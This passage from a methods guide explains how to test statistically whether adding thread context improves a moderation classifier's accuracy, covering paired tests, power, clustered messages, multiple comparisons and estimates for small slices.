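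Their significance test was also strict. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they swapped the two versions' outputs for about half of the comments and checked whether the resulting difference was at least as large as the real one. They counted a gain as significant only if this happened in fewer than 1% of the repetitions, whereas most researchers use 5%. With a standard error of 1.9 points, a gain would have needed to be about 4.4 points to count as significant.

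The null result is therefore good evidence that joining the parent to the target did not raise Perspective's AUROC by ten points, but it can't rule out a gain of three or four points, which might matter to a large forum. It is weaker evidence about the models the team trained for each split, because random variation in training adds to the error.

### Testing a gain on the same messages

In the invented grid from the section on input length, adding context fixed 100 errors and introduced 40 among 1,000 short messages, and it fixed 45 and introduced 35 among 1,000 long ones. The standard way to test such a gain is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. It uses only the messages that the classifier got right in one run and wrong in the other. If context made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally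 likely to be an error fixed or an error introduced. With u errors fixed and v introduced, the test statistic is

χ² = (u − v)² / (u + v)

The statistic is 60²/140, or 25.7, for the short messages and 10²/80, or 1.25, for the long ones. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so only the gain on short messages is significant.

The same counts give the size of the uncertainty. In a slice of n messages, the standard error of the gain in accuracy is

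SE = √(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a gain of 6.0 ± 2.3 points on short messages and 1.0 ± 1.8 points on long ones.

A tester who knows only that accuracy rose from 78% to 84% can't tell how many predictions changed. Treating the two runs as if they used different messages would widen the margin of error on short messages from 2.3 to 3.4 points, and offsetting this would take more than twice as many messages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors along with the separate scores.

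Some guard models give different verdicts on identical inputs, which adds noise to every measured gain. Testers can reduce this noise by running each message several times and averaging the results. In an example from Miller with an even spread of easy and hard questions, two runs per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs could cut it by two-thirds at most, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against reducing the noise by making the model's output less random, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance.

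### Testing whether two gains differ

The argument for length slices predicts a larger gain on short messages than on long ones, so the tester has to test the difference between the two gains. If the slices are independent, the standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the gains' squared standard errors. The table shows the result for the grid and for a smaller test with the same rates of fixed and introduced errors.

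| Messages per slice | Gain on short messages | Gain on long messages | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.0 ± 1.8 | 5.0 ± 2.9 |
| 100 | 6.0 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 5.5 | 5.0 ± 9.1 |

With 1,000 messages per slice, the tester can conclude that the gains differ, but with 100, the true gain on long messages could be the larger one.

Testers often skip this calculation and report that context helped significantly in one slice but not in the other, which does not show that the gains differ. Suppose the gains are 4.0 ± 3.4 points and 3.0 ± 3.4 points. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 1.0 ± 4.8 points. Overlapping intervals also do not prove that two gains are equal. Gains of 5.0 ± 2.3 and 1.0 ± 1.8 points have slightly overlapping intervals, but their difference of 4.0 ± 2.9 points is significant.

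Measuring the difference in gains between two slices takes far more data than measuring the overall gain. Suppose the overall gain has a standard error of s, and the tester splits the messages into two equal slices with similar variation. Each slice has half the data, so its gain has a standard error of √2 × s. The standard error of the difference is √(2s² + 2s²), or 2s. If the difference is also half as large as the overall gain, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the tester needs 4², or 16, times as many messages to detect the difference as reliably as the overall gain.

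The difference in gain between two slices is harder to estimate when the slices are unequal in size. If one slice holds 10% of the messages and the other 90%, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 times that of the overall gain. This is a serious problem when one slice contains the context-sensitive cases, which may make up only 5% of a random sample.

Before collecting data, testers can calculate the power of the planned test, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. A version of Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of messages needed in each slice for 80% power at the 5% level:

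n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) / D²

D is the difference in gains that the tester wants to detect. V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the change per message in the two slices, where a fixed error counts as 1, an introduced error as −1 and no change as 0. In the grid, the variances are 0.136 and 0.080, so the tester needs about 680 messages in each slice to detect a five-point difference and about 4,200 to detect a two-point difference.

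For more complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The tester generates thousands of artificial test sets with the expected effect, runs the planned test on each and counts how often the result is significant. They used this approach to estimate the smallest improvement in accuracy that well-known language benchmarks could detect with 80% power. For a benchmark with 147 cases, it was 5.3 points, while the average improvement researchers had claimed was 1.7 points. For one with 1,725 cases, it was 1.6 points, and the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points.

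Low power also makes significant results misleading. If the true difference in the grid is five points, a test with 100 messages per slice has a power of only about 19%. The observed difference must exceed 9.1 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction will overstate the true difference by at least 80%. If only significant results are published, published estimates of how much the benefit of context varies between slices will be too high.

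### Several messages from one thread

All of these calculations treat messages as independent. Messages from the same thread often share a topic, participants and slang, so context may help with most of them or with none. Suppose each thread supplies m messages, and the changes for any two messages in a thread have correlation ρ. The variance of the average gain is then larger than for independent messages by a factor of

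1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 messages per thread and a within-thread correlation of 0.1, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Confidence intervals should be 1.7 times as wide as they would be if the messages were independent, and 1,000 messages provide about as much information as 345 independent ones.

Gao and Huang's data are a more extreme case, because the roughly 1,500 news comments came from the discussions of only ten articles. If the correlation within each discussion was also 0.1, the variance would be 15.9 times as large, leaving the equivalent of about 94 independent comments. Their five-point gain in F1 could then be much less certain than if all the comments were independent.

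The tester does not have to guess the correlation. Write d for the change on one message and d̄ for the average change. Miller's formula for clustered data adds up the deviations within each thread before squaring them:

SE = √[sum over threads of (sum over the thread's messages of (d − d̄))²] / n

On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this kind of correction raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but on RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about 10%. The effect of clustering therefore varies a lot between datasets. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the confidence intervals from those evaluations should be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

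The tester can also resample whole threads at random and recalculate the result each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each one together. The method is convenient when short and long messages come from the same threads, because the tester can recalculate the difference in gains for each resample without assuming that the slices are independent. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of language models. Software can't make up for having very few threads, though. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave unreliable intervals on small datasets, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage.

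### Choosing cut-offs and slices after seeing the results

The data don't determine where "short" ends, so a tester may try several cut-offs and report the one that gives the largest difference. Suppose context helps equally at every length, and the tester compares shorter with longer messages at the three cut-offs that divide the messages into quarters. The chance of at least one comparison being significant at the 5% level is about 12%. This chance rises as the tester tries more cut-offs, but more slowly than for independent tests because the comparisons share most of their messages.

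The simplest solution is to choose a cut-off in advance, such as the median length. A regression that treats length as a continuous variable needs no cut-off, but it has to assume some shape for the relationship. A tester who has already searched can use a permutation test, which means shuffling the lengths among the messages, repeating the entire search and recording the largest difference relative to its standard error. After a few thousand shuffles, the tester checks whether the real search produced a larger value than 95% of the shuffled ones.

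False alarms also become more likely when a tester divides the data by topic, language, platform and type of harm. Across 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold with no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but also keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With m tests, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

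False-discovery corrections limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. In the most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, and counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. The table applies both methods to five invented slices.

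| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm | False-discovery threshold | Significant under false-discovery control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.024 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | No | 0.04 | No |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | No | 0.05 | No |

Without correction, four of the five would count as significant. Holm's method suits a company that wants to advertise a gain in a particular slice, since even one false claim would be a problem. False-discovery control is more useful for choosing which slices to investigate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes the tests are independent or related in certain ways, which may not be true of overlapping slices.

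Correcting the p-values for the number of slices tested does not stop the largest measured gain from being an overestimate. Suppose context adds three points in each of 20 slices, and each measured gain has a standard error of three points. The largest of the 20 measured gains will average about 8.6 points. A tester who measures that slice again on fresh messages will get three points on average. If the tester uses the fresh messages for a single test chosen in advance, its p-value needs no correction for the original search.

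A study of hospital patients suggests that slice rankings can be very unstable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) ranked 158 overlapping groups of patients by an index that combines the disagreement between two models with the group's death rate. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.03 with the size of the disagreement in a separate part of the data. The correlation is low partly because the two rankings measured somewhat different things, but it gives little reason to trust the order of the slices without checking it on a second sample.

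### Automatic slice search

Software can search through far more slices than a tester would define by hand. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) present one such system, Slice Finder, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. It starts with slices that have one property, such as a country, then adds further properties such as age. For each slice, it tests whether the model's average loss (a measure of error) is higher than on the rest of the data. It also requires a minimum effect size:

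effect size = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

This requirement excludes differences that are statistically significant only because the slice is huge. Among the slices that pass, Slice Finder ranks those with few properties and many cases higher, because they are easier to understand and matter more to overall performance. To limit false discoveries, it uses a method called alpha-investing. The search starts with a fixed amount of tolerated error, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a similar search that sets a minimum slice size and examines the most promising slices first.

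Chung and colleagues note that the search can also compare two models if the user replaces the loss with the difference between their losses. A tester could therefore search for slices where context makes a classifier worse by using its loss with context minus its loss without context. These slices would be candidates for a fresh test.

Some systems form slices by grouping similar cases instead of using recorded properties. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) divided 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 such groups to evaluate a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from its accuracy on the rest of the data. But the share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied, from 8% to 61%, and AUROC, which does not depend on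 that share, differed significantly in only one group.

That group also had the lowest accuracy. The model had labelled nearly every image in it positive, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other images. Bissoto and colleagues had formed the groups partly from the model's predictions, so the search may have created some of this imbalance by putting many positive predictions in the same group. Testers measuring how a moderation classifier performs on a kind of message should define slices by features of the messages, not by the classifier's verdicts.

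### Estimates for very small slices

A search through combinations of properties soon reaches slices with only a few dozen cases. Adu Bonsu simulated normal-approximation intervals for such groups, with 1,000 repetitions at each size:

| Cases in the group | Share of 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91.4% |
| 25 | 92.9% |
| 50 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 95.5% |
| 200 | 95.6% |
| 500 | 94.3% |

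From 50 cases upwards, coverage differs from 95% by no more than the simulation's random error. These results appear to apply to Adu Bonsu's index, however, and do not show that 50 cases are enough for other measures. Bowyer and colleagues found worse coverage for accuracy even with 100 cases. Intervals with reasonable coverage also don't guarantee a reliable test. In another of Adu Bonsu's simulations, a rule for detecting disagreement between two models gave a positive result for 60.6% of the 25-patient groups in which the models performed equally well.

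Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a toolbox for analysing model performance in small groups. It uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and recall, and a separate AUROC interval for groups of 50 or fewer, where the usual method has poor coverage. It tests differences between groups by permutation and applies Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. It also accepts any metric that is an average over cases, so a moderation tester could enter the change in each message's result when context is added and compare the average gain between slices.

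The toolbox's choice of comparison group needs care. For example, the toolbox compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over and leaves out everyone else. It would likewise compare short messages in game chats with long messages from elsewhere, so a difference in gains might come from either length or topic. Sutariya and Petersen demonstrate the toolbox on two sets of medical images but do not measure how often it gives false alarms.

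More data is the best remedy for a small slice, but testers can also borrow information from other slices. One approach, empirical Bayes, moves each slice's estimate towards the overall average:

adjusted gain = average gain + T / (T + SE²) × (measured gain − average gain)

T is the variance of the true gains across slices, which the method estimates from the data. Suppose the average gain is three points, T is 4, and two slices each have a measured gain of 12 points. The adjusted gain is 3.9 points for a small slice with a standard error of six points, and 10.2 points for a large slice with a standard error of one point.

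The regression method of Herlihy and colleagues is similar but also uses what the slices have in common. For example, an estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on results for other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. The regression includes a separate term for every group, so it can still reproduce a group's own result when the data strongly support it. A penalty on the size of the terms pulls weakly supported results towards the overall pattern, and its strength is set by checking the method's predictions on held-out data.

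Herlihy and colleagues tested this on repeated samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 cases. They compared the estimates with results from the full set of about 74,000 admissions. The regression was much more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still had about the right coverage. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for it.

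They did not test the method on context gains. Pooling would probably help with those too if gains vary smoothly with length or topic, but it could hide an unusual slice. If context adds 30 points on a rare kind of coded threat and almost nothing elsewhere, pooling would pull an estimate based on 15 messages most of the way towards zero. Testers should therefore report the original estimate and the number of harmful cases next to the adjusted one, and collect more messages from any small slice where a missed threat would do serious harm.
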